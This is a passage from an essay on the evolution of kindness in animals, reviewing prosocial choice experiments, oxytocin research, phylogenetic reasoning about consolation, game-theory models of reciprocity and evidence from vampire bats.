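In a prosocial choice test, an animal pulls one of two trays or picks one of two tokens. Both options bring it the same food, but one also feeds its partner. The chooser loses no food by being generous, so if it has any concern for its partner, it should choose the option that feeds both. The usual control is to remove the partner. A stricter one keeps the partner present but out of reach of the food, since some animals work harder merely because they have company. To check that the chooser understands the task, the experimenter can open the partition between the animals and let it collect the partner's portion for itself.

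Many researchers have skipped the last check, whether the animals understood the task. In one experiment, chimpanzees showed no concern for their partners, but they also chose correctly on only 58% of trials when they could take the food on the partner's side themselves. In another, ravens chose at random in the trials that tested their understanding. We can't tell from either result whether the animals cared. A further chimpanzee experiment is harder to dismiss because it checked understanding and used the stricter control. The chimpanzees delivered food to the partner's side equally often whether or not the partner could reach it.

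Rats with a live partner chose to feed both themselves and the partner 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. They showed no such preference when the partner was a toy. The live partners were strangers, which is unusual in this research. The best-controlled positive result comes from Marshall-Pescini and her co-authors, who tested pet dogs. The dogs pulled a tray that fed only the other dog, and pulled for longer when that dog was familiar than when it was a stranger. They stopped sooner if the familiar dog was present but could not get the food. They always resumed when they could pull food for themselves again, so they had not forgotten the task or tired of it. This is good evidence that dogs want a familiar companion to be fed, although their preference for familiar dogs limits what the result shows about kindness.

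Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) note in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* that tests of assistance generally produce more helping than tests of choice. This may be partly because animals have more to keep track of in a choice test, and visible food may distract them. But in an assistance test, the partner can prompt the helper by reaching or begging. Choice tests may therefore miss concern that exists, and helping in assistance tests may be only a response to a prompt. Dogs have fed their partners when pulling trays and touching tokens, but not when they had to choose a place to stand.

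A more natural task does not by itself ensure that animals will act mostly to help others. In *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025) built a large seesaw for dwarf goats, which like to climb. A goat that stepped on a platform at one end lowered a food dispenser at the other, where a second goat could eat. Ten of the 12 goats learned to use the seesaw without training, and they used it more when the dispenser held food. The researchers classed an action as selfish if the goat went to the dispenser within five seconds of leaving the platform, and as prosocial otherwise. They classed 66% of the 1,581 actions as selfish.

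The remaining third are not good evidence of generosity. The researchers' model classed about 53% of actions as prosocial in the control sessions, when neither goat could get food, compared with 41% and then 26% in the two sessions with food. The model must therefore be counting other behaviour as prosocial, such as climbing for fun. The control sessions also lacked the light and noise that announced food, which may be why the goats used the platform less. Pahl and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and report that donors got some of the food themselves in 12.9% of cases. They also found that prosocial actions lasted longer, which would give the other goat more time to eat, but a goat trying to reach the food itself would step off sooner anyway.

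### Missing studies

Published experiments may also be an unrepresentative sample. Researchers may never write up a study in which rats ignore their trapped companions, because it makes a less interesting story than one in which they free them. Small samples make this worse, because a chance result can look dramatic with only three or eight animals. When a group shows no effect, researchers may also be tempted to look for individuals that do. The three cockatoos may be real helpers, but researchers would need to test the same three again to find out.

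Bias can also make animals look less kind. Brocard and colleagues argue that researchers tend to report differences between species and under-report similarities, which would exaggerate the contrast between generous humans and selfish apes. Using a statistical method that can also support the absence of a difference, they found no evidence that humans and chimpanzees differed in how strongly they favoured the kinder characters in video clips. However, only four chimpanzees completed the study, and preferring kind characters does not show that an animal is kind itself.

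Journals do publish negative results, including those with ravens, meerkats and dolphins, but nobody knows how many others remain unpublished. This doubt applies less to results that sceptics have reproduced, such as rats releasing trapped rats. Wan and colleagues accept that rats reliably do this, and several of the laboratories that have confirmed it favour the explanation that rats want company.

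## How many times did caring evolve separately?

Chimpanzees, bonobos, ravens and prairie voles all comfort companions in distress, but they are not necessarily four separate pieces of evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos are so closely related that they very probably inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. All four species could have done so too, if the behaviour is old enough.

### A small family tree

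The tree below shows how seven of the animals discussed so far are related, and whether researchers have seen them console others.

```
              ┌── chimpanzee      consoles
          ┌───┤
      ┌───┤   └── bonobo          consoles
      │   └────── most macaques   do not
  ┌───┤
  │   │   ┌────── prairie vole    consoles
──┤   └───┤
  │       └────── meadow vole     does not
  │   ┌────────── raven           consoles
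  └───┤
      └────────── jackdaw         does not
```

Two histories fit the observations perfectly. If the common ancestor of all seven did not console, the simplest history is that consolation evolved three times, in the ancestor of chimpanzees and bonobos, in prairie voles and in ravens. If the common ancestor did console, consolation evolved once, and macaques, meadow voles and jackdaws each lost it.

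Biologists often prefer the evolutionary history with the fewest changes, a principle they call parsimony. The result depends on how they weigh the gain of a trait against its loss.

| History | Origins | Losses | Total if both count as 1 | Total if an origin counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One origin, before birds and mammals split | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Two origins, in early mammals and in ravens | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
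| Three origins | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If consolation is as easy to evolve as to lose, three origins is the simplest history. But complicated traits are usually easier to lose than to evolve, and a single origin becomes the simplest history if consolation is more than one and a half times as hard to evolve as to lose. Nobody knows the actual ratio.

A single classification can also change the answer. The jackdaws were wild and the ravens lived in an aviary, so the difference between them may be due to the setting. If the jackdaws are left out, one origin and three origins both require three changes. The classification of the macaques is also doubtful, since the tolerant Tonkean macaques do console, and the others may be able to console but not dare to.

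### Evidence for separate origins

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. If ravens and apes both inherited consolation from it, the behaviour must have survived in both lines of descent since then, through enormous changes in bodies, brains and ways of life. If consolation evolved separately in each line, it need not have lasted that long.

Closely related species also differ in their social behaviour, so it can evolve quickly. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, unlike their close relatives, meadow voles and montane voles. According to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in brain circuits that deal with reward, while in montane voles the receptors are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. A change like this could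 plausibly evolve many times, because it only requires moving existing receptors.

However, the fact that caring can evolve quickly is weaker evidence for separate origins than it seems. If selection can easily produce a behaviour, it can probably also remove it, which makes a single ancient origin followed by many losses more believable.

### An old family of hormones

The best evidence for shared inheritance comes from brain chemistry. *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish* notes that researchers have found some version of oxytocin in every vertebrate they have studied. Birds have mesotocin, and most fish have isotocin. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* uses the name oxytocin only for the mammalian molecule, and suggests that it evolved to support mammals' care of their young, whereas the wider family of molecules is mainly involved in reproduction.

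Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, tested whether oxytocin has a similar role in fish. Zebrafish that see others in distress start to behave in the same way. Using mutants that lacked oxytocin or its receptors, the researchers found that the hormone was both necessary and sufficient for this contagion. The fish brain regions involved, including the striatum and the lateral septum, receive direct connections from neurons that produce oxytocin, and they correspond to regions involved in emotional contagion in rodents. Akinrinade and colleagues conclude that oxytocin regulates basic empathic behaviour across vertebrates.

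If they are right, fear contagion is older than the split between birds and mammals, and both groups inherited the innermost layer of de Waal and Preston's Russian doll. The ecologist Carl Safina told the Associated Press (2023) that catching fear from others helps any animal that lives in a group survive when one member spots a predator. But a fish can benefit from this without caring about the fish that raised the alarm.

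Oxytocin doesn't always make animals friendlier, either. The neuroscientist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press that it works more like a thermostat, setting what matters socially at a given moment, and may prompt an animal to run away or to court. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* concludes that the hormone's effects in zebrafish may not be prosocial, and cites a study in which fish without working oxytocin receptors developed better social behaviour. One possible explanation the paper gives is that the role of oxytocin neurons changed as more sophisticated social life evolved.

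Octopuses have a relative of the hormone too, yet their young fend for themselves from the moment they hatch. The hormone family is therefore older than most of the care it now supports, and its presence in two caring species doesn't show that their common ancestor cared. Similarly, birds and bats have the same bones in their wings, but their common ancestor couldn't fly.

### Prairie voles without the receptor

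Even in prairie voles, attachment depends less on oxytocin than researchers had thought. In earlier experiments, females given oxytocin came to prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor prevented this. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to create three lines of voles with no working receptor. They housed each mutant with an ordinary vole of the opposite sex for a week, then let it choose between this partner and a stranger. Mutants of both sexes in all three lines spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, as ordinary voles do. Most also attacked the stranger more than the partner, although males in one line showed no clear difference.

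The mutants also spent as much time with their pups as ordinary voles did. Mothers nursed some of their young, which was a surprise because mouse mothers without the receptor cannot release milk and lose all their pups. But the mutant voles' pups weighed less at weaning, and in one line significantly fewer litters survived.

Voles born without the receptor may have developed another way to bond, which would explain the conflict with the drug studies. Berendzen and colleagues found no rise in oxytocin or in vasopressin, a closely related hormone, but could not rule out subtler compensation. Oxytocin may also act through a vasopressin receptor, or the drugs may have affected something besides their intended target. The last possibility also applies to the consolation experiment, in which such a drug stopped voles from comforting their partners. Berendzen's team did not test consolation, so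 we do not know whether the mutants would still comfort their partners.

Oxytocin still affects how voles treat each other. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (2026) reports that females without oxytocin receptors were less friendly when they first investigated an unfamiliar male, while males without them were friendlier to unfamiliar females. The females nonetheless became more affectionate towards their partners over time. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes another experiment, in which females with extra oxytocin receptors in a reward region of the brain behaved more like parents towards unfamiliar pups.

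If one species can form bonds in more than one way, separate lineages may have done so too. Berendzen and colleagues note that as social attachment evolved in different animals, it repeatedly came to depend on oxytocin and vasopressin. The lineages share these hormones by inheritance, but each separately evolved a new use for them.

### Did helping grow out of parental care?

One explanation for this repeated use is that helping grew out of parental care, a hypothesis Stephanie Preston set out in 2013. Parents must notice when their young are in trouble and act at once. A brain that makes them do so might also respond to helpless, distressed animals that are not their offspring. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a study of people by Preston's group, reports only "preliminary support" for this idea.

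*Social interdependencies*, a 2026 paper on the origins of morality, notes that a bird with chicks has to leave them to find food and then bring back food it could have eaten. Its motivation must persist even when it can't see or hear the chicks, which looks more like care than the ants' response to a smell does. According to the paper, the same regulatory system also operates in animals that help raise others' young.

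The hypothesis explains contagion less well. *Caring animals and care ethics* cites the view that relationships between parents and offspring were one of the main settings in which empathy evolved. But zebrafish catch each other's fear even though they scatter their eggs and leave them. Parental care therefore does not seem to have been necessary for contagion, though it may have been for concern.

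Parental care is also not enough to make a species help others. Meadow vole mothers raise their pups, but meadow voles did not console shocked companions. A male stickleback guards his eggs and fans them with fresh water, but will eat the eggs in another male's nest. Japanese macaque mothers nurse and carry their infants for months, yet did not comfort even their own infants after an attack.

A defender could reasonably reply that the hypothesis explains where the mechanism came from and does not require every parent to extend it to others. But then something else must explain why some species extend it and others do not, because the hypothesis alone fits both equally well. A more informative test would be whether helping resembles parenting in its details, such as whether helpless or infant-like individuals receive more help and whether the same brain circuits are active. The voles with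 extra receptors are a small piece of evidence of this kind.

If the hypothesis is true, the number of origins depends partly on the history of parental care. Crocodiles and most birds guard their young, but most turtles and lizards abandon their eggs. The common ancestor of birds and mammals may therefore have cared little for its young, which would suggest that helping evolved separately in the two groups. De Waal has written that empathy is "probably as old as mammals and birds", which could mean that it arose once in their common ancestor or separately near the beginning of each group.

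### When does repeated evolution support a general law?

Even if caring evolved several times separately, that would not show that it is likely to evolve wherever animals are social. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun, the results would be radically different. His critics answered with long lists of examples of convergent evolution. In *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell (2020) replies that most of these are shallow replays, in which evolution repeated itself among animals that already shared a basic body plan. Gould's view allows for such repetition, because he thought the body plan itself arose by accident.

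*Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) gives the example of sticklebacks, small fish that became isolated in separate glacial lakes. They repeatedly lost their pelvic armour because selection switched off the same gene. This is poor evidence about anything other than sticklebacks. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition", meaning that they depend on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different. In true convergence, the similarity does not depend on such machinery. Drum-like ears, for example, evolved more than 20 times in insects and also in vertebrates, which build them in a radically different way. Such ears probably recur because of the physics of sound.

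The number of times a trait evolved separately is therefore a poor guide to how natural it is. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but only because there were ants to imitate. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount 2018) also reports that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, perhaps because they share genes and patterns of development, and that outcomes differ more as the populations' histories diverge.

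Powell and Mariscal judge a trait that evolved repeatedly by its specificity, independence and scope. Specificity is how precisely we can describe what evolved. "Helping others" is vague enough to include both ants and apes, while "unprompted contact that calms a distressed companion" is precise enough to be interesting. Independence is how little the repeated cases depend on shared mechanisms. Scope is how common the necessary conditions are, and it is limited by the rarest of them. Care would have a fairly wide scope if it needed only helpless young and parents that raise them, but a narrow one if it also needed the particular hormone circuits of vertebrates.

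Independence is the hardest to judge, because related animals always share some machinery. For example, the gene Pax-6 helps start eye development in both vertebrates and insects. Powell and Mariscal still regard complex eyes as a strong case of convergence, because the gene does not determine how the lens and retina are arranged. To dismiss a repetition, we would have to show that the shared machinery produced the feature and could easily have been different.

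In the evolution of care, oxytocin could be more like Pax-6 or more like the stickleback gene. The mutant voles formed bonds without the oxytocin receptor, which suggests that the hormone is more like Pax-6. Disabling a gene is the kind of test that Powell and Mariscal recommend. But bonding with a mate is different from concern for a companion in distress. Ravens and apes also share more than one hormone, including old brain regions that might make care easier to evolve in vertebrates than in other animals.

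Even if care evolved only once, that would not prove it was a fluke. If an early ancestor already cared, its descendants inherited care and had no need to evolve it again, however likely they would have been to do so. Whether care was a fluke still depends on how unrelated animals responded to the same pressures.

### The animals nobody tested

In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Powell described a "bundling fallacy", the assumption that traits found together in one animal belong together everywhere. Science fiction writers do this when they imagine intelligent aliens with the bodies of octopuses. We may be making a similar mistake when we associate kindness with large brains, warm blood and long lives, because researchers have mostly looked for it in animals with those traits.

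*Collective Emotional Contagion in Zebrafish* notes that emotional contagion has been studied extensively in mammals and birds. The examples in *Caring animals and care ethics* are pigs, chimpanzees, geese, dogs, mice, rats, prairie voles and chickens. Fish have been studied much less, which *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* suggests may be because of their limited cognitive abilities and doubts about whether they feel pain. Such assumptions can be self-confirming, because researchers won't find contagion in animals they don't test. An animal's appeal probably also affects how much attention it gets. An elephant that puts its trunk to a companion's mouth appears to be comforting it, but few observers would recognize comforting behavior in a turtle.

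The missing animals matter because crocodiles, turtles and lizards are all more closely related to birds than mammals are. If researchers tested them properly and found no consolation in any of them, a single ancient origin would require six losses in the tree above instead of three. A single origin would then be the simplest history only if an origin were more than four times as hard as a loss. If crocodiles and turtles did console, a single origin would look much more likely.

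A defensible estimate is that consolation, as a behaviour, evolved one to three times among the seven animals in the tree. No estimate for care is defensible, because nobody has established the motive securely enough in any of these species to mark it on a tree. To improve these estimates, researchers would need to run the same test, with the same controls, on several close relatives of each species that consoles, choosing the relatives before anyone knows how they behave. They could also test consolation in the voles that lack oxytocin receptors, and block mesotocin in ravens after a fight. If the ravens stopped consoling but otherwise remained friendly, as the drugged voles did, that would strengthen the case that birds and mammals share a mechanism for consolation, although they could still have started using it for that purpose separately.

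## Does repeated interaction by itself favour kindness?

Biologists and economists have used mathematical models of repeated encounters to examine the reasoning behind the broad claim that repeated interaction favours kindness. The models track what individuals do and what they gain from it, so they can show when helping others benefits the helper, but a further argument is needed to show when caring about others does too.

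The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory of reciprocal altruism in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless somebody jumps in, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning along with him. If the two never meet again, the rescuer has taken the risk for nothing. If they later change places and the rescued man returns the favour, each has cut his risk of dying from one in two to about one in ten, whether or not they are related.

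If two men are to take turns saving each other from drowning, the one saved first does best by staying on the bank when his turn comes to help. Trivers argued that selection would favour not only calculation but also emotions that keep such exchanges going, including gratitude, guilt, anger at cheats, and a sympathy that grows with the other's need.

### When cooperation pays

The standard model of Trivers's problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses a simple version in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a player earns the following in one round:

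| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both defect for this reason, each earns 0 instead of the 2 they would have earned by both cooperating.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that the two will play another. The partner begins by cooperating and continues for as long as the player does, but stops for good after a defection. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so a player who always cooperates earns *b* − *c* that many times over. A player who defects earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays when

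$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to

$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

With these numbers, the chance of another round, *w*, must be more than one third. If *w* is 0.5, the players meet twice on average, and lasting cooperation earns 4 while defection earns 3. If *w* is 0.2, they meet 1.25 times on average, so cooperation earns only 2.5 and defection still earns 3. The threshold is the same if the partner plays tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy that answers each defection with a single defection.

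We can also write the condition as *wb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. But this applies only when the partner already reciprocates. If nobody else cooperates, the first player to do so loses *c* and gets nothing back.

### Partners who cannot repay

The result changes if the partner is too weak to return much. Suppose a player still loses 1 by helping and the partner still gains 3, but the player gains only 0.5 when the partner helps. Each round of cooperation now leaves the player 0.5 worse off, so a longer relationship only increases the loss, from 1 over two rounds to 5 over ten. A player that accepts the partner's help once and gives nothing gains 0.5. Cooperation does worse at every value of *w*. The formula uses the benefit the helper gets back, so *w* would have to be more than 1/0.5 = 2, and a probability can't be more than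 1.

Reciprocity can still support favours to the weak if they take little from the helper. If helping took only 0.2 from the stronger player, that player would end up better off whenever *w* was above 0.4. But reciprocity gives no reason to help a partner who can return nothing, however little the favour takes, and kindness as defined here must extend to such partners.

Repetition gives people a better reason to treat strangers well, because strangers may be able to repay them. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) describe and then criticise the hypothesis that people evolved to treat a first meeting as the possible start of a long relationship. On this hypothesis, misjudging a lasting partner does people more harm than being needlessly nice to someone they won't meet again.

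Suppose the payoffs are the same, a stranger starts by cooperating, and lasting partners have a 0.9 chance of another round each time. Cooperating with a lasting partner earns 20 and defecting earns 3, so treating a lasting partner as a passer-by loses 17. Treating a passer-by as a lasting partner loses only 1. Cooperating therefore has the higher average payoff if more than one stranger in 18 turns out to be a lasting partner. Selection could thus produce people who are good to strangers they will never see again. It would be less likely to make them good to somebody who is plainly dying, or to members of a distant group whom their ancestors seldom met twice.

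### Unfair bargains

Even between equals, the condition *w* > *c*/*b* shows only that cooperation can last. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists have generalised this in a group of results called the folk theorem. If players are likely enough to meet again, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

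Repeated interaction can establish cooperation, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes in summarising the folk theorem, but it can also establish exploitation. In our game, a player can guarantee itself at least 0 by never cooperating. Suppose that Ann cooperates in every round and Bob only in every second round. Ann averages 0.5 a round and Bob averages 2.5. If Bob would stop cooperating altogether as soon as Ann held back, Ann does better to put up with the arrangement.

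Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unfair bargain without the other's agreement. Their "zero-determinant" strategies, named after a step in the algebra, fix a relationship between the two players' long-run earnings. An extortionate player uses one to claim a larger share of the gains. It needs to remember only the previous round. In our game, for example, a player can make sure of earning twice as much as its partner by cooperating with these probabilities:

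| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five rounds out of seven. The extortioner then averages about 2.29 a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while the partner averages 1.14. If the partner never cooperates, both soon earn nothing. The partner can raise its own earnings only by raising the extortioner's by twice as much. As Press and Dyson point out, the best response for a player that simply evolves towards higher earnings is to accept the extortion.

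But extortion works badly once it becomes common. Two extortioners cannot each earn twice as much as the other unless both earn nothing. In a population of extortioners, a player who always cooperates would average 1.14 while the extortioners earned nothing from each other, so cooperation could spread. This illustrates the conclusion of *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation emerge.

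Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous strategies over extortionate ones. A generous player forgives a partner who defects, and accepts a larger loss than the partner when cooperation breaks down. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies could replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy, and other strategies could not replace them. When the researchers allowed every possible strategy for the repeated game, selection still favoured generous ones disproportionately.

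This is the most encouraging result for the broad claim, but "generous" here describes a pattern of moves. A forgiving player does well because other players can cooperate in return. Extortion may also survive where extortioners never interact with one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* gives the example of host species that exploit the smaller organisms living inside them. The same could be true of any two populations that differ in power and interact mainly with each other.

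People do not always resist extortion either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and the people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds of program. They might have been less willing to give in to a person. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that players who refuse to give in can bring about fairness and cooperation, but they must give up some earnings for a while, which a weak partner may be unable to do.

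### Repetition and rival groups

In the games so far, a player either cooperates or does not. Animals can also vary how much they help, for example by grooming a companion for one minute or ten. Efferson and colleagues therefore modelled a game in which players could give any amount. One player gave some or all of its resources to another, for whom the gift was worth twice as much. The second player then gave something back, which was also worth twice as much to the first. In the repeated version, each pair usually played 100 times. The players lived in groups of 24, and either 8 or 16 members of each group moved away in every generation.

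Each player's strategy was a first gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. Escalating players gave more than they had received, up to the maximum, and de-escalating players gave less. When the researchers allowed only simple rules such as these, cooperation often spread and lasted. It collapsed when they also allowed "ambiguous reciprocity", in which a player gives more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous one did.

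The collapse began when cooperation was at its highest. Once everyone gave generously, players rarely met a stingy partner, so selection had little effect on how they would respond to one. Their rules drifted at random until some became easy for ambiguous players to exploit. Ambiguous players then spread, and de-escalating players replaced them. Playing 1,000 times instead of 100 made little or no difference, and cooperation also stayed very low when gifts were worth four times as much to the recipient.

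Stewart and Plotkin's results look much more favourable to cooperation, partly because their players could only cooperate or defect. Efferson and colleagues argue that lessons from such games do not apply when gifts can vary in size. Their argument is strong for grooming and food sharing, which vary by degree, but weaker for an act such as opening a trap, which an animal either does or does not do. Efferson and colleagues also say that real examples of reciprocal altruism in animals are surprisingly rare.

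Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation on its own either. Groups of cooperators can displace others by having more resources, even though selfish members do better within each group. In the model, this led to cooperation only when few individuals moved between groups, small differences in resources largely decided which group won, and cooperators did not take their gains to another group before the contest. Otherwise, the groups were too similar or the more cooperative ones did not win often enough.

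Together, repetition and group competition often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition let reciprocators do well, and competition removed groups in which cooperation had begun to decay. The differences between groups could be small, only 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. The players that evolved began with large gifts and escalated within their own group, but they gave outsiders little and de-escalated.

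Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction with the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Participants played the game once, for money, with a member of either their own group or the other. Each received five units of local currency, according to a press release from the University of Zurich. The odds of a larger first gift were about six times as high when the partner belonged to the same group. People who moved second tended to give more than they had received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was an outsider.

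Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern. The experiment is weak evidence about how the behaviour evolved, because people also learn whom to trust from parents, neighbours and past conflicts. Two groups cannot represent humanity, and the game measured gifts rather than concern for others. The model's result matters more for the broad claim. If it is roughly right, repeated interaction alone is not enough even for lasting cooperation, and the addition that makes cooperation last also limits it to members of the same group.

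*Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a laboratory study in which competition between groups greatly increased cooperation within them, even though the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round. This result and Efferson and colleagues' finding that competition alone is unreliable can both be right. Competition in the laboratory changed what people could earn by cooperating, and they could respond at once, whereas Efferson and colleagues asked which dispositions would evolve over many generations.

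### Choosing partners for their feelings

Players in these games cannot leave a bad partner for a better one. Many animals can choose whom to groom, sit with or support, and the strongest argument for the broad claim depends on this freedom. The economist Robert Frank made that argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

Frank began with situations in which people could cheat without being caught. Two people might run a restaurant together, one managing the money and the other buying the food. If each cares only about profit, each will cheat whenever it is safe, and since both know this, they may never open the restaurant. Somebody who would feel too guilty to cheat is a better partner. If others can recognise that guilt, the person with a conscience gets opportunities that a calculating person does not. Frank thought people often can, from blushes, tone of voice and facial expressions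 that are hard to produce at will.

A simple version of the argument uses the same payoffs as before, in a game that two players play only once. Sincere players always cooperate, and fakers never do. Let *a* be the chance that a sincere player ends up with a sincere partner, and *d* the chance that a faker does. A sincere player earns *ab* − *c* on average and a faker earns *db*, so sincerity pays when

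$$(a-d)\,b > c$$

Suppose half the players are sincere, and players are good at judging one another, so that *a* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2. Sincere players then earn 1.4 and fakers earn 0.6. If fakers learn to look more sincere, so that *a* falls to 0.6 and *d* rises to 0.4, sincere players earn 0.8 and fakers earn 1.2. With random pairing, *a* and *d* are equal, and sincere players always earn less than fakers. The condition has the form of Hamilton's rule again, because in both cases helping spreads only if enough of the benefit goes to others who help.

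This argument improves on reciprocity because it explains why an animal might care, not just act as if it did. It can work without repeated meetings, although animals that live together have more time to learn who is sincere. However, it requires animals to be free to choose their partners, and signs of feeling to be harder to fake than to show sincerely. Trust must also bring gains that watching and punishing could not, since a calculating player behaves just as well under constant observation. Frank expected some fakers to persist, because checking takes effort and people stop doing it when nearly everyone is honest.

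Frank wrote about humans, and these conditions may be uncommon in other animals. Ravens and chimpanzees, which console others, do form selective friendships. Most macaques do not console, possibly because a strict hierarchy leaves them little freedom to choose partners. A defender of the broad claim could offer this explanation, but it would make kindness depend on a particular kind of social life, which is closer to the narrow claim.

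The argument also gives less support to kindness than to loyalty. A partner wants to know that I will not cheat them, but need not care how I treat anyone else. Frank replied with the example of people who tip in restaurants far from home, where they will never need good service again. If honest feelings are hard to switch on and off, someone who trained themselves not to tip there might become less trustworthy to their friends too.

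Kindness to outsiders might also help to prove sincerity, since a calculating person has little reason to help somebody who cannot return the favour. Suppose that helping outsiders lowers a sincere player's payoff by 0.2 a round but raises its chance of finding a sincere partner from 0.8 to 0.9. The better chance adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the player gains more than it loses. If nobody sees the help, or if seeing it doesn't affect whom others choose as partners, the player loses 0.2 a round.

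Whether care reaches outsiders depends on what partners look for and on how hard it is to care only about friends. Partners who value a gentle character will favour kindness to the weak. But where food is short or neighbours are hostile, somebody who feeds an outsider may look like an unreliable ally, and partner choice would then favour people who care only about their own side.

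## How common is reciprocity among animals?

Trivers's theory gave biologists reason to expect reciprocity in many species, because many animals spend years among the same companions. But three decades of research had produced few convincing examples when the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein wrote *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), in which he accepted that reciprocity was rare and sought to explain why. In *Cooperation between non-kin in animal societies*, Clutton-Brock (2009) agreed that firm evidence was rare, and thought that many apparent exchanges between unrelated animals were probably something else. Stevens and Hauser (2004) argued that reciprocity is rare because it is mentally demanding. An animal has to remember who did what for it and resist taking a favour without returning it.

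### Other reasons to help

Mutual help among animals is not always reciprocity. Two sisters may groom each other equally because each gains, through kin selection, from helping a relative, and neither would necessarily stop if the other did.

In mutualism, both animals gain at once. African wild dogs can each get more food by hunting together than by hunting alone, so a dog that joins the hunt needs no repayment. In pseudo-reciprocity, the helper gains later from something the recipient does for its own benefit. A bird that helps to raise a neighbour's chicks may be safer in the larger group that results, even if none of those chicks ever helps it in return. Clutton-Brock also suggested manipulation, in which an animal may, for example, give up food because a persistent beggar makes the food more trouble to keep.

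It can be hard to tell whether animals are returning help or acting for their own immediate benefit. Small birds often gather to harass a predator, and field experiments with pied flycatchers supported the idea that neighbours join in to return past help. *Game theory in biology* gives reasons for doubt. Parents with a nest nearby often start the mob, and birds that join later run less risk and benefit if the predator leaves. Many of these later birds belong to other species, and it would be surprising if birds kept track of favours across species.

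### Vampire bats

The best-known example of reciprocity is the common vampire bat, which feeds only on blood and dies after two or three days without a meal. A bat that has fed can regurgitate blood for one that has not. *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984) reported that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity for repayment. But the wild bats seldom fed non-relatives. Of the 110 donations Wilkinson saw, 70% were from mothers to their pups, according to *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013). For 21 of the other donations, the researchers knew how the two bats were related and how often they roosted together, and only one of these was between non-kin.

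Wilkinson also tested nine captive bats, nearly all unrelated, from two populations. Each night he kept one bat hungry, then returned it to the others, which had fed. The bats shared blood 13 times, 12 of them between bats from the same population. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat that it had fed before, and on four of them it did. This was more than chance would predict, but six occasions is a very small sample for a textbook example. Critics suggested that the bats had mistaken each other for kin, that they fed anyone in the group, or that they gave in to harassment.

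*Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) describes a larger experiment that answered most of these objections. Over two years, the researchers induced sharing on 48 days by fasting 20 bats that had lived together for a long time. The food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. About 64% of the pairs that shared were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than hungry bats did, which is evidence against harassment as the explanation.

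The bats did not take strict turns, however. Giving within each pair was fairly balanced over the whole study, but the amount a bat gave on one occasion correlated only weakly (0.28) with the amount it had last received from the same partner. A hungry bat usually got blood from several others, four on average. Carter and Wilkinson concluded that nobody had yet done the decisive test, which would be to prevent a bat from repaying its partners and see whether they stopped feeding it.

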